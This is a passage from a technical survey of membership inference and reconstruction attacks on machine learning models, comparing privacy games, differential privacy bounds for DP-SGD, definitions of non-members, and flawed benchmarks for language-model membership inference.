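In the reconstruction game, the adversary knows every training record except one, has a prior distribution for the missing record, and must use the model to reproduce that record to within a stated error. Salem and colleagues prove that average-case membership security does not imply security in this game. The counterexample is again the published sum, because an adversary who knows the other records can recover the missing one exactly.

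A guarantee against average-case membership inference does not imply one against reconstruction, even though anyone who can reconstruct a training record should also be able to recognise it as a member. This is because the reconstruction adversary has n − 1 training records that the average-case adversary lacks. The strong membership inference game gives its adversary those records too, and a guarantee in that game does imply one against reconstruction.

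Suppose the missing record is one of two equally likely candidates, and a reconstruction attack has probability γ of recovering it with an error less than half the distance between them. The strong adversary can run this attack and choose the candidate closer to the result. This choice is right with probability at least γ, so the adversary's advantage is at least 2γ − 1. If no adversary has an advantage above 0.1 in the strong game, no such reconstruction can succeed more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

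Salem and colleagues extend this to other priors, but their theorem applies only to attacks that succeed at least half the time. It doesn't cover an attack that reconstructs 5% of records, which would be alarming if nobody could have guessed them. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that also covers such attacks. Let q be the highest success rate that an adversary could achieve without the model. With the model, the adversary's success rate is at most the highest TPR that differential privacy allows a strong membership adversary at an FPR of q. The same bound applies to attribute inference and "singling out", which means finding a description that fits the unknown record and no other.

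For the single DP-SGD step, the highest TPR at an FPR of q is Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 1), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An adversary that could guess a record one time in 10,000 without the model can reconstruct it at most 0.33% of the time with the model. The limit of 0.38 on the advantage would only show that this rate is below about 38%.

Kulynych and colleagues apply their method to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, for which ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The generic DP formula allows an attribute attack to gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing. An analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant that describes an algorithm more fully, lowers this limit to 73 points, and their bound lowers it to 52.

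For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the reported bound is close to zero. This is less reassuring than it looks, because guessing that everybody is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time. Even an attack that identified every patient could therefore improve on that accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

The tighter analysis also lets developers use less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify text by sentiment, and limited the gain from reconstruction to 15 percentage points. The model's accuracy was 70% with the noise their bound required and 52% with the noise the Rényi analysis required.

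Security against reconstruction implies very little about membership. One can turn a membership attack into a reconstruction attack by picking a possible record at random and outputting it if the membership attack accepts it. The constant is then one divided by the number of possible records, or about one in a billion for records with 30 yes-or-no attributes. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) notes that DP-SGD has defeated leading reconstruction attacks even with ε between 100 and a billion. The failure of those attacks is weak evidence that the same models hide membership.

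### Direct bounds for DP-SGD

A developer can also bound the advantage for DP-SGD without first computing ε and δ. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) study an adversary who has to determine which of several candidate records was in the training set, and who knows all the other records and sees the model after every step. They show that the worst case is always two equally likely candidates, so a bound for that case covers any number of candidates and any prior.

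Each step uses the target with probability p. Over T steps there are 2^T possible patterns of use, and each pattern produces a different normal distribution of noisy gradients. Cherubin and colleagues approximate this mixture by a single normal distribution whose centre is p times the target's gradients. In the worst case, the two candidates' gradients point in opposite directions at every step. If σ is the noise's standard deviation divided by the clipping norm, the largest advantage is approximately

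2Φ(p√T/σ) − 1.

With one step, every record in the batch, and σ = 1, this gives 0.68, as the previous section found for replacement. To keep the advantage below 0.02 over 5,000 steps, a developer needs a p of at most about 0.00035σ.

The formula is orders of magnitude faster to compute than standard numerical methods, but if the developer ignores its approximation error, the result is not a strict guarantee. With p = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the error was at most 0.01 for up to 50 passes through the data and about 0.02 at 100 passes. The error was large for σ below 1, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using the formula in that range.

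On the Adult data, the direct bound on the advantage was about 0.1 when ε was about 0.5, less than half the 0.24 that the generic formula gives. Cherubin and colleagues still consider this risk relatively high for an ε that most people would call extremely safe. The direct bound allows a TPR of up to 20% at an FPR of 10%.

A limit on the advantage is less informative about attacks with few false positives. In one example, the limit allows a TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1%, but calculating the best TPR at each FPR gives a limit of only 1.2%.

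They also derive a bound for attribute inference. It can't be proved tighter than the membership bound in general, because two values of an attribute might produce opposite gradients. Their modified DP-SGD therefore measures during training how much the attribute can change each gradient. For their most accurate models, the limit on the advantage on Adult was 0.12 for membership and 0.07 for age. On a dataset of shopping records, it was 0.13 for membership and 0.01 for whether a customer had bought a particular item. The measured limit can reveal who was in the training set, so they advise developers not to publish it if membership is sensitive.

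All these bounds for DP-SGD assume an adversary who watches training. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) explains that standard analyses also assume the adversary knows the sum of the other clipped gradients at each step, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

Cherubin and colleagues tried but failed to find a tighter bound for an adversary who sees only the final model. The target changes the model, which changes the other records' gradients in later steps, so those gradients also carry information about the target.

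An experiment in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) shows how small a single record's effect on a released model can be. It compared neural networks trained with and without a target record in 150 trials. Including the target raised its membership score on average, but the score's standard deviation across trials was 62 times that increase. With 97.5% confidence, the attack's accuracy was at most 53.4%, although the networks were only 37.8% accurate on test data. This result bounds only this attack's accuracy, so a developer who wants a proof still has to assume an adversary who sees the intermediate models.

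## When a challenge point counts as a non-member

In the average-case game, the challenger draws non-members from the population, and the record it draws may already be in the training set. Yeom and colleagues still count such a record as a non-member. Carlini and colleagues have the challenger draw a record from outside the training set. Their rule fits the ordinary meaning of "non-member", and it seems odd to penalise an adversary for recognising a training record, as the first rule does. But under their rule, the adversary can learn something about whether the target is a member from the target record alone.

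### What the target reveals under exclusion

Yeom and colleagues chose their rule so that members and non-members have the same distribution, which means an adversary can't infer anything about the coin from the target alone. Excluding training records changes Pr[z | b = 0] but not Pr[z | b = 1]. A record with probability p in D is absent from all n draws in S with probability (1 − p)^n. A common record is therefore almost always in S and rarely available as a non-member, so an adversary who knows D can treat it as a likely member.

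Salem and colleagues give an extreme example in which one record, x₀, has probability ½ and m other records share the remaining probability equally. (A survey in which half the respondents return a blank form would have this kind of distribution.) The adversary ignores the model and answers "member" exactly when z is x₀.

- If b = 1, z comes from a random position in S, which holds x₀ with probability ½. The TPR is ½.
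- If b = 0, z can be x₀ only if all n draws missed it, which has probability 2^−n. Even then the challenger may draw something else, so the FPR is below 2^−n.

The advantage is therefore above ½ − 2^−n, or more than 0.499 for a training set of ten records. It would be the same even if the training algorithm ignored its data. In Yeom and colleagues' game, a non-member is also x₀ half the time, so the same adversary has an advantage of zero.

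### The price of keeping training records

Yeom and colleagues' version has the opposite fault, because it can make a model that hides nothing look fairly safe. Suppose the model publishes its whole training set and the adversary answers "member" exactly when z is in it. The TPR is 1, but the FPR is μ, the probability that a fresh draw is already in S. The advantage is then 1 − μ, which Yeom and colleagues give as the maximum. In the example, with n = 10 and m = 1,000,

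μ = ½ · (1 − 2^−10) + ½ · (1 − (1 − 1/2000)^10) ≈ 0.502.

The first term is for x₀ and the second for the other records. The two rules therefore give these advantages:

| Adversary | Training records kept | Training records excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model, answers "member" for x₀ | 0 | 0.4995 |
| Knows S, answers "member" for every record in it | 0.498 | 1 |

The true maximum in Yeom and colleagues' game is about 0.559 here, slightly higher than 1 − μ, because an adversary can also count how many copies of a record are in S. If x₀ fills only three of the ten places in S, a member is x₀ 30% of the time and a fresh draw is x₀ 50% of the time. The adversary should then answer "non-member" for x₀, even though it is in S. When every record in S has a probability below 1/n, counting copies doesn't help and the maximum is exactly 1 − μ.

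An auditor can also exclude training records and correct the score with Salem and colleagues' general formula, (P − G)/(1 − G), where G is the success rate an adversary could reach without the model. In the example, G is about 0.75, so the adversary who ignores the model scores 0 and the one who knows S scores 1. The auditor has to know D well enough to compute G, which is feasible for a small table but not for photographs.

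### How much the choice can matter

Salem and colleagues list this choice among the "less important" differences between games, although their counterexample shows that it can matter. If the challenger plays both games with the same training set, model and first draw from D, the games differ only when that draw is already in S, which has probability μ. The TPR is the same in both games, so any adversary's advantage differs between them by at most μ. For photographs, or records with hundreds of measurements, exact repeats are so rare that the choice makes almost no difference.

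Overlap between fresh draws and the training set S can matter for tables with few columns. Suppose a hospital's records contain only an age (90 values), a sex and one of 50 diagnoses, which makes 9,000 possible records, all equally likely. With 1,000 patients, the chance μ that a fresh draw matches a training record is about 10.5%, so Yeom and colleagues' rule limits the advantage to about 0.895. Excluding training records from the draw does no harm here, because every record is equally likely to be in S and the target alone reveals nothing about membership. In a real table, though, some combinations are far more common than others, so exclusion would let an adversary learn something about membership from the target alone.

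A small μ can also matter if researchers score attacks at a very low false positive rate. If μ is 0.5%, an adversary who knows S has an FPR of 0.5% in Yeom and colleagues' game, although all of its "false positives" are in the training set. A researcher who reported only the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would understate how much that adversary knows. Exclusion suits this scoring better, provided that no record is so common that an adversary could infer its membership from that alone.

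### Splitting a finite pool

Most experiments avoid both faults because researchers don't draw from D. Carlini and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images and used another 25,000 from the same collection as non-members. In a random split, each image is equally likely to land in either half, so an adversary can't infer the coin flip from the image alone. If no image occurs twice, an adversary who knows S can also win every round.

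Duplicates bring both faults back. If two copies of an image land in different halves, an adversary who recognises the training copy will also call the other a member, which counts as a false positive. If the researcher then deletes every non-member that also occurs in the training half, common records disappear from the non-members, as in Salem and colleagues' example. Removing duplicates before splitting avoids both faults, but the model then trains without the repeats that real data contain, and repeats affect how much a model memorises.

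Recent papers still define non-members in different ways. *DIME* (2026), which attacks image generators called diffusion models, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* both exclude training records from the non-members. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) does too, in a game about developers who try to remove the influence of some records from a finished model. The adversary has to say whether the target comes from outside the training set, from the records the developer removed or from those the developer kept. Exclusion makes sense here because the three groups shouldn't overlap, although they still can if a removed record has a duplicate among the kept ones.

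Other papers make the finite pool part of the game itself. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, the data form a graph, such as a social network. The challenger trains on some of the nodes and takes non-members from the rest. The adversary sees the entire graph. According to the paper, this makes the adversary stronger, but a worst-case assumption is suitable for audits.

In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026), the adversary first draws N candidates from the population. The training set consists of n independent draws from those candidates, so some may occur more than once and others not at all. A candidate is left out of the training set with probability (1 − 1/N)^n, which is about 37% if n = N. All candidates are equally likely to be members before the adversary sees the model. An adversary with an accurate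 membership test can run it on every candidate to recover the training set, which links membership inference to reconstruction.

### Near-copies and range membership

Photographs and long texts are rarely repeated exactly, but near-copies are common. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that the usual game treats a mirror image of a training photograph as a non-member, although it shows the same face. When they tested image classifiers with mirror images instead of the originals, the AUC of ordinary attacks fell by 20%. An audit that uses exact training records is therefore weak evidence about an adversary who holds a slightly different version, but auditing with that version instead may miss what the model has memorised.

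Their range membership game gives the adversary a set of possible records instead of one:

1. The challenger draws S, trains θ and flips a fair coin to get b.
2. If b = 1, the challenger picks a training record and a range that contains it. If b = 0, the challenger draws a record from D and picks a range that contains it but no training record.
3. The adversary receives θ and the range, and guesses whether any training record lies in it.

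A range is the set of all records x′ within a distance ε of a centre x:

R = {x′ : d(x′, x) ≤ ε}.

The auditor chooses d to reflect what is sensitive. For a partly redacted record, the range might contain every way of filling in the redacted parts.

Tao and Shokri's attack samples records from the range, scores each with an existing attack such as LiRA, discards some of the extreme scores and averages the rest. Taking the highest score would be unreliable because the sample usually doesn't include the training record, and existing attacks sometimes give high scores to artificial records that were never in the training set.

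They compared this attack with one that scores only the centre of the range. In the main tests, the centre itself was never a training record. The gains in AUC, using RMIA or LiRA to score each record, were:

| Data | Contents of a range | Gain with RMIA | Gain with LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Possible completions of an incomplete record | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered versions of one image | 0.021 | 0.011 |
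| CelebA | Photographs of one celebrity | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| AG News | Sentences that differ in up to eight words | 0.012 | 0.038 |

These gains are modest, and they don't carry over to low false positive rates. At an FPR of 1%, the range attack with LiRA had a lower average TPR than using the centre alone on all four datasets (2.5% compared with 5.2% on Purchase-100). Tao and Shokri call the experiments a proof of concept and warn against using these low-FPR figures to judge the attacks. The evidence that ordinary attacks miss near-copies is stronger than the evidence that the new attack finds them.

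The range game also excludes training records, which matters more for ranges than for single records. If a fresh draw falls in a range with probability q, the chance that none of the n training records falls in it is (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.1% and n = 10,000, that is about one in 22,000. Such a range would almost never appear with b = 0, so the adversary could answer "member" whenever a range seemed to cover that much of the population. Tao and Shokri largely avoid this in their experiments by building each range around a single record or person from one side of a split. An auditor who uses wider ranges should check how well an adversary does without the model.

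### Edited sentences as non-members

Researchers sometimes create non-members by making small changes to members, which keeps the source and style the same. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests this approach on OLMo-2, a family of language models whose main training text is public. A searchable index of that text counts the exact copies of any sentence. Nik Khah took sentences from the middle of six novels, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, and kept the edited versions that weren't in the index.

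The models gave the original a higher probability than its edited version in more than 90% of 92 such pairs, and typically gave its words about 1.5 times the probability. In the two smaller models, this gap was about as large for originals with a few copies as for those with hundreds. In the largest model, it grew somewhat with the number of copies, though within the margin of error. Nik Khah concludes that the gap mostly reflected the author's better choice of word. An attack that compared each original with its edited version would be right more than 90% of the time without detecting membership.

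A yes-or-no label also leaves out how many copies of a sentence are in the training text, and the attack's AUC differed with that number. For the smallest model, the loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 on those with 100 to 999. On twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, it reached 0.83, although twelve lines are too few for a precise estimate. Two of the edits to the famous lines turned out to be in the training text because people had written those variants themselves.

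### Membership by shared n-grams

For language models, developers often define membership by overlap. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an n-gram is a run of n tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines a definition under which a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any training text. Setting n to the length of the text requires an exact match, and a smaller n makes more texts members. Nik Khah's edited sentences are non-members under exact matching but members at n = 5, because a sentence of ten or more words with one word changed still has five unchanged words in a row.

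Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can reproduce texts that are non-members under this definition:

1. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.
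3. They deleted every passage that shared an n-gram with one of these 50-token sequences, and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.
4. They ran the completion test again on the deleted sequences.

With exact matching (n = 50), the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. With n = 5, they completed about 1%, but the filter removed about 31% of the training tokens, compared with about 0.05% for exact matching. A definition under which nearly a third of a large training set overlaps with these short sequences would leave few ordinary texts as non-members.

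Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving completions and found near-copies of every one, so these completions don't show that models can reinvent long passages by chance. Many were standard wording, such as the text about a family's coat of arms that a genealogy website repeats for each surname. Most of the completions that survived the strictest filter were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-match experiment with 1,000 sequences and an OLMo-2 model, also notes that much of the memorised text is software licences and other boilerplate.

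Liu and colleagues then showed that a developer could exploit the definition. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models were very unlikely to have seen, and made up to 2,000 disguised versions of each. One method replaced tokens with random ones often enough that no n-gram survived, and another randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens. After brief further training on the disguised versions, many models reproduced the original text. Even a model with 500 million parameters did so when half the tokens in each version were random. Such a developer could truthfully report that the text shared no n-gram with the training data, and an adversary who identified the text as a member would be wrong under the game's definition.

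### Distance, matched controls and the coin

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object that Liu and colleagues' non-members include near-copies of training text. Under their own definition, a sequence is a non-member only if no training sequence of the same length lies within a distance ε of it. They also require a comparison with matched non-members, called controls. With N controls, they compute

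p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1),

and conclude that the model has memorised the text only if p is at most α. If the controls really are non-members and otherwise resemble the texts under test, the chance of a false claim about any one non-member is at most α.

They applied this test to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from a later year. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, with a corresponding false positive rate of 1.84%. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out not to be a genuine non-member. A hidden member among the controls makes this test more cautious, because it can only raise the score that a text has to beat. In an ordinary evaluation, a hidden member makes a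 good attack look worse.

The two groups largely agree on the facts, since Liu and colleagues also attribute the surviving completions to near-copies and simple patterns. Cooper and colleagues' definition deals better with naturally occurring near-copies. But a developer could still hide a text by using disguised copies, because a version with half its tokens replaced is far from the original by any count of changed tokens.

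A game needs no similarity threshold if the coin decides whether the challenger adds the target to the training set. The other records, including any near-copies, are the same either way, so "non-member" means that the challenger didn't add this record. Near-copies then reduce the adversary's advantage, because the model learns much the same thing with or without the target. Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment makes a similar comparison. For the sequences that survived exact matching, the completion test succeeded whether or not the exact text was in the training set, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases.

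A model may expose private content even when the adversary's advantage in such a game is low. If the training data contains slightly different copies of a private letter, removing one may barely change the model, which may still reproduce the letter. The coin-based game measures what adding one particular record reveals, but a range or overlap definition better tests whether the model exposes any version of the letter. In a hospital's table, by contrast, the nearest record usually belongs to another patient. If it counted as a match, the adversary would learn only that someone similar was in the training set, which is not a disclosure about the person in question.

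## When members and non-members come from different sources

The average-case game draws members and non-members from one distribution, but the records a real adversary tests may be more varied. If a hospital trains a model on its own patients' records, the adversary may also test records from other hospitals, whose patients differ in age, income and illness. Humphries and colleagues argue that researchers who test attacks only on identically distributed records underestimate the risk in such cases. They define a game with several sources of data.

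### The mixture game

Let D₁ to D_K be K distributions, such as the patient populations of the K hospitals in a city. A round runs as follows:

1. The challenger picks one of the K distributions at random, draws n training records from it, and trains the model θ.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
3. If b = 1, the challenger picks a random training record as the target z. If b = 0, the challenger picks one of the other K − 1 distributions at random and draws z from it.
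4. The adversary receives z and θ, and guesses b. It knows all K distributions, but not which one supplied the training set.

An adversary without the model can only guess, because each hospital is equally likely to supply the target whether b is 1 or 0. With the model, the adversary may be able to work out which hospital the training data came from.

Suppose hospital A treats only people over 60, hospital B treats only people under 40, and each has 10,000 patients. One of them publishes its patients' average age, with enough random noise to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1. If ages run from 0 to 100, replacing one patient moves the average by at most 0.01 years, so noise that almost never exceeds one year is enough. The adversary can therefore tell which hospital the average describes, and answers "member" whenever the target is in that hospital's age group. Its advantage is close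 to 1. If all targets came from hospital A's population, as in the average-case game, the same ε would limit the advantage to 0.05.

### Why differential privacy gives no useful bound

The bound for the average-case game holds because the coin changes only one training record. In the mixture game, the coin can change all n, since the training records all come from z's own hospital if z is a member and from another hospital if it isn't. Differential privacy limits the effect of replacing one record to a factor of e^ε, so replacing all n can have an effect of up to e^(nε).

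Humphries and colleagues give an extreme example in which each distribution produces the same record every time, so the training set is either n copies of the target or n copies of another record. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the factor is e^100, which allows an advantage of almost 1. They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which limits what a single record can change.

### Experiments with dependent data

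Humphries and colleagues ran the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues and two versions of the loss-threshold attack on small neural networks trained with and without differential privacy. They didn't adapt the attacks to exploit differences between sources. For comparison, they merged the members and non-members of each experiment, split them again at random, and repeated the training and the attacks.

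To see how large the effect could be, they divided the Adult census records into two dissimilar groups with a clustering algorithm. They trained on 10,000 records from one group and took 10,000 non-members from the other. At ε of 1 or more, the advantage was close to perfect, although the bound for the average-case game is 0.46 at ε = 1. Swapping the groups gave very similar results. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the advantage was about 1 at ε = 10.

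A milder test varied the share of men in the training set, kept the non-members half men and half women, and deleted the gender column. A model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 was about as vulnerable to the attacks as one trained on balanced data with no privacy protection. When at least 75% of the training records were men's, the attacks' advantage could be negative, because the model predicted women's incomes more accurately even when trained only on men, and the threshold attacks treat a low loss as a sign of membership. Education had a similar effect. The attacks beat the average-case bound when most members had little education and did poorly when most had more.

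The negative results point to a weakness in the experiments. An attack that tends to label easily classified records as members has a higher advantage when the members are easy to classify and a lower one when they are hard. These effects tend to cancel in the mixture game because it picks the training distribution at random, but each experiment fixes which group supplies the members. A high advantage with one group as members may therefore only mean that those records were easier to classify. The clustering result is stronger evidence because it held whichever group supplied the members.

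They also tested sources that might differ in practice:

| Members | Non-members | Advantage compared with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in one of four heart disease datasets | Patients in the other three | Significantly higher for each dataset |
| 423 pupils at one Portuguese school | 226 pupils at another | Higher |
| 10,000 hospital stays in one Texas health region | 10,000 stays in other regions | Modestly higher |
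| 10,000 records from one extract of the US census | 10,000 records from another research group's extract | Considerably higher |

The heart disease experiment used each dataset in turn as the training set, whereas the other three experiments tested only one direction. The census result is surprising because both datasets came from the same 1994 census and the experiment used only the ten attributes they shared. The group that compiled one dataset had filtered the records, while the other group specified no filters. Differential privacy made little difference here. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to DP-SGD adding less noise when the training set is larger.

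### Splitting the advantage in two

Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage in the mixture game combines ordinary membership leakage with leakage from property inference, in which an adversary tries to learn a statistical property of the training data, such as which hospital it came from.

Their proof adds a third kind of target, a fresh record from the training distribution that the challenger did not use in training. For a given adversary, let

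- s be the probability that it answers "member" for a training record,
- f be the probability that it does so for a fresh record from the training distribution, and
- o be the probability that it does so for a record from another distribution.

The advantage is then

s − o = (s − f) + (f − o).

The first difference, s − f, is the adversary's advantage in the average-case game, averaged over the K possible training distributions.

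The second difference, f − o, compares two targets that were both left out of training. The challenger picks both distributions at random, so the order of the choices doesn't matter. It could first draw z from some distribution D_i, and then use the coin to decide whether to train the model on D_i or on another distribution D_j. The coin, model and target have the same joint distribution either way. In the new order, guessing the coin means guessing which distribution the model was trained on. An adversary in that game needs no target from the challenger. It can draw its own z from D_i, run the membership attack, and answer "D_i" whenever the attack answers "member". The second difference is therefore an average of property inference advantages, and

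mixture advantage ≤ max Adv(membership in D_i) + max Adv(D_i versus D_j).

The first maximum is over all K distributions and the second is over all pairs. Differential privacy limits only the first term. Salem and colleagues prove separately that even security in the DP distinguishing game does not imply security against property inference. In the two-hospital example, the first term is at most 0.05, so nearly all the advantage comes from property inference.

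An auditor can measure the two parts by testing the attack on all three kinds of record. If the attack outputs "member" for 60% of training records, 55% of fresh records from the same hospital and 20% of records from other hospitals, its advantage is 0.40, of which 0.05 is membership leakage and 0.35 is property inference.

Humphries and colleagues collected part of this evidence in the gender experiment, where they also measured accuracy on 2,500 unused records with the same gender balance as the training set. This accuracy was very similar to the accuracy on the training records, especially at low ε. For the correct-label rule, s − f equals the difference between these accuracies, so most of that rule's advantage against the balanced non-members must have come from property inference. Humphries and colleagues instead use the same figures to warn that an owner who tests a model only on similarly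 biased data may think it safer than it is.

### Is the second part membership leakage?

Humphries and colleagues have a good case that their game is more realistic. Organisations train on the data they have, which is rarely a random sample of the people an outsider might ask about. A correct guess about a patient's membership exposes the patient, whether the clue came from the patient's own record or from the typical age of the hospital's patients. The model also contributes to the guess, since the target alone reveals nothing about membership in this game.

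However, the game has no non-members from the training distribution, which hides many of the mistakes an adversary would make in practice. Suppose 100,000 people in the city are over 60 and 10,000 of them are hospital A's patients. An adversary who recognises hospital A from the published average would label all 100,000 people as members and be wrong about 90,000 of them. By the standard of Shokri and colleagues, this is not membership leakage, because the average reveals as much about the 90,000 non-members as it does about the 10,000 patients.

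The property term may describe information that isn't secret. A hospital usually puts its name on its model, so the adversary already knows where the training data came from and can rule out many candidates without querying the model. If the source is secret, revealing it can do harm, and adding noise to hide individual records won't prevent that harm.

The total advantage reasonably predicts how well an attack will separate members from non-members in a mixed list of candidates, but an auditor needs s − f to measure what the model reveals about the people whose data it was trained on.

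### How language model benchmarks broke the game

Developers of large language models often keep their training text private, and outsiders can rarely afford to retrain the models. In 2023, two research groups therefore built test sets for models that were already public. They took likely members from popular sources of training text and non-members from text that appeared in the same sources after the model's training cutoff. WikiMIA, the best-known of these test sets, combines Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 onwards. Attacks reached AUCs of 0.74 on WikiMIA and 0.88 on a similar set of books.

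Benchmarks that draw members and non-members from different sources are worse than the mixture game, where the challenger picks the training distribution at random and keeps the choice secret. In WikiMIA, the members are always the older pages, so an adversary can win by reading the dates.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* how much the choice of non-members affects an attack's score. They ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with its own test split. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, no attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. The best attack on Wikipedia articles had an AUC of 0.579, which rose to 0.796 when they replaced the non-members with articles written at least three years after the members.

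Some researchers describe distinguishing members from later texts as a realistic game with practical uses, though not the classical membership game. It is hard to see who would need the model to tell the two apart, since a text's date is usually known or easy to guess from its content.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and ignored the models altogether. Their "blind" baselines looked only at the candidate texts, and on all eight benchmarks they tested, these baselines beat the best published attack. Some of the results were:

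| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (older books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

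For WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words was enough. For the arXiv papers from all earlier months, the baseline labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, with no false positives.

Several of these benchmarks were designed to prevent such tricks. The Gutenberg set matched members and non-members by original publication date, but the website's standard preface differed between the two groups because the site had changed it, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html". LAION-MI's non-member captions were translated into English, which removed stray Russian letters from them but left those in some members' captions. Even a one-month gap produced differences. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a certain conference's file marking.

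In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) similarly found that Min-K% Prob, an attack that scores a text by its least likely tokens, separated texts by period rather than membership. They proposed testing whole datasets instead of individual texts.

If a blind baseline beats an attack, we can't tell from the benchmark whether the attack detects membership at all. Even if the attack narrowly beats the baseline, that doesn't show it detects membership, because a better classifier might find further differences between the texts.

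### Filtering can bring the problem back

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* and found at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on data collected this way. Meeus had led one of the two 2023 studies that introduced the practice. A word-counting classifier had AUCs from 0.60 to above 0.99 on the flawed benchmarks, but close to 0.5 on random splits of the Pile.

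A random split has its own difficulty, because many non-members share passages with the training text. Duan and colleagues therefore removed the non-members that overlapped most with the training text. They used a light filter for their main experiments and, to study the effect of overlap, a much stricter one that kept only texts with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. The table combines their best attack on the largest Pythia model with the word-counting results of Meeus and colleagues on the filtered data:

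| Text | Attack, light filter | Word counts, light filter | Attack, strict filter | Word counts, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Medical papers | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| arXiv papers | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The strict filter made the attacks look much better, but it also improved the results from word counts. Texts that share little with the training data tend to be unusual, and a classifier can detect that without using the model. Duan and colleagues found that attacks did poorly except on code, where word counts did almost as well as the attack even with the light filter. They warn that the strict filter departs from the standard game and don't recommend it for benchmarks.

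The problem has persisted since these 2024 studies. In 2026, a classifier given only the images had an AUC of 0.99 on the Flickr photographs in VL-MIA, a benchmark for models that process both images and text, while the best attack that used a model had an AUC of 0.71. The later Wikipedia passages that Cooper and colleagues used as controls may have a milder form of the problem, since their newer topics could make them harder for the model to continue.

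Meeus and colleagues recommend evaluating attacks on members and non-members that were separated at random. Researchers can use models whose developers published a random test split, plant random sequences in the training text, or fine-tune a model on a random half of a small dataset. For data collected after the model was trained, they also suggest statistical corrections, such as comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. The one-month result of Das and colleagues suggests such comparisons need care.

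### Language models in a properly randomised game

The failures on random splits left open whether language models leak little about membership or whether the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with LiRA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, which also appeared as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of web documents and trained each model on a random half of it, so dates and formatting couldn't reveal which documents were members.

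With 128 reference models, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 against models trained for one pass on the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for their size. Doubling the reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The attack did better when the models were trained on the same text repeatedly. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Against a larger model, its AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

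Larger models were more vulnerable to membership inference when Hayes and colleagues kept the training set at 8.3 million documents. But when the amount of training text grew with the model, the attack's AUC peaked at 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 at 1 billion.

Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as the most likely members of one model's training set, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues couldn't practically extract any of those members, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attack can identify a document as part of the training set even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it.

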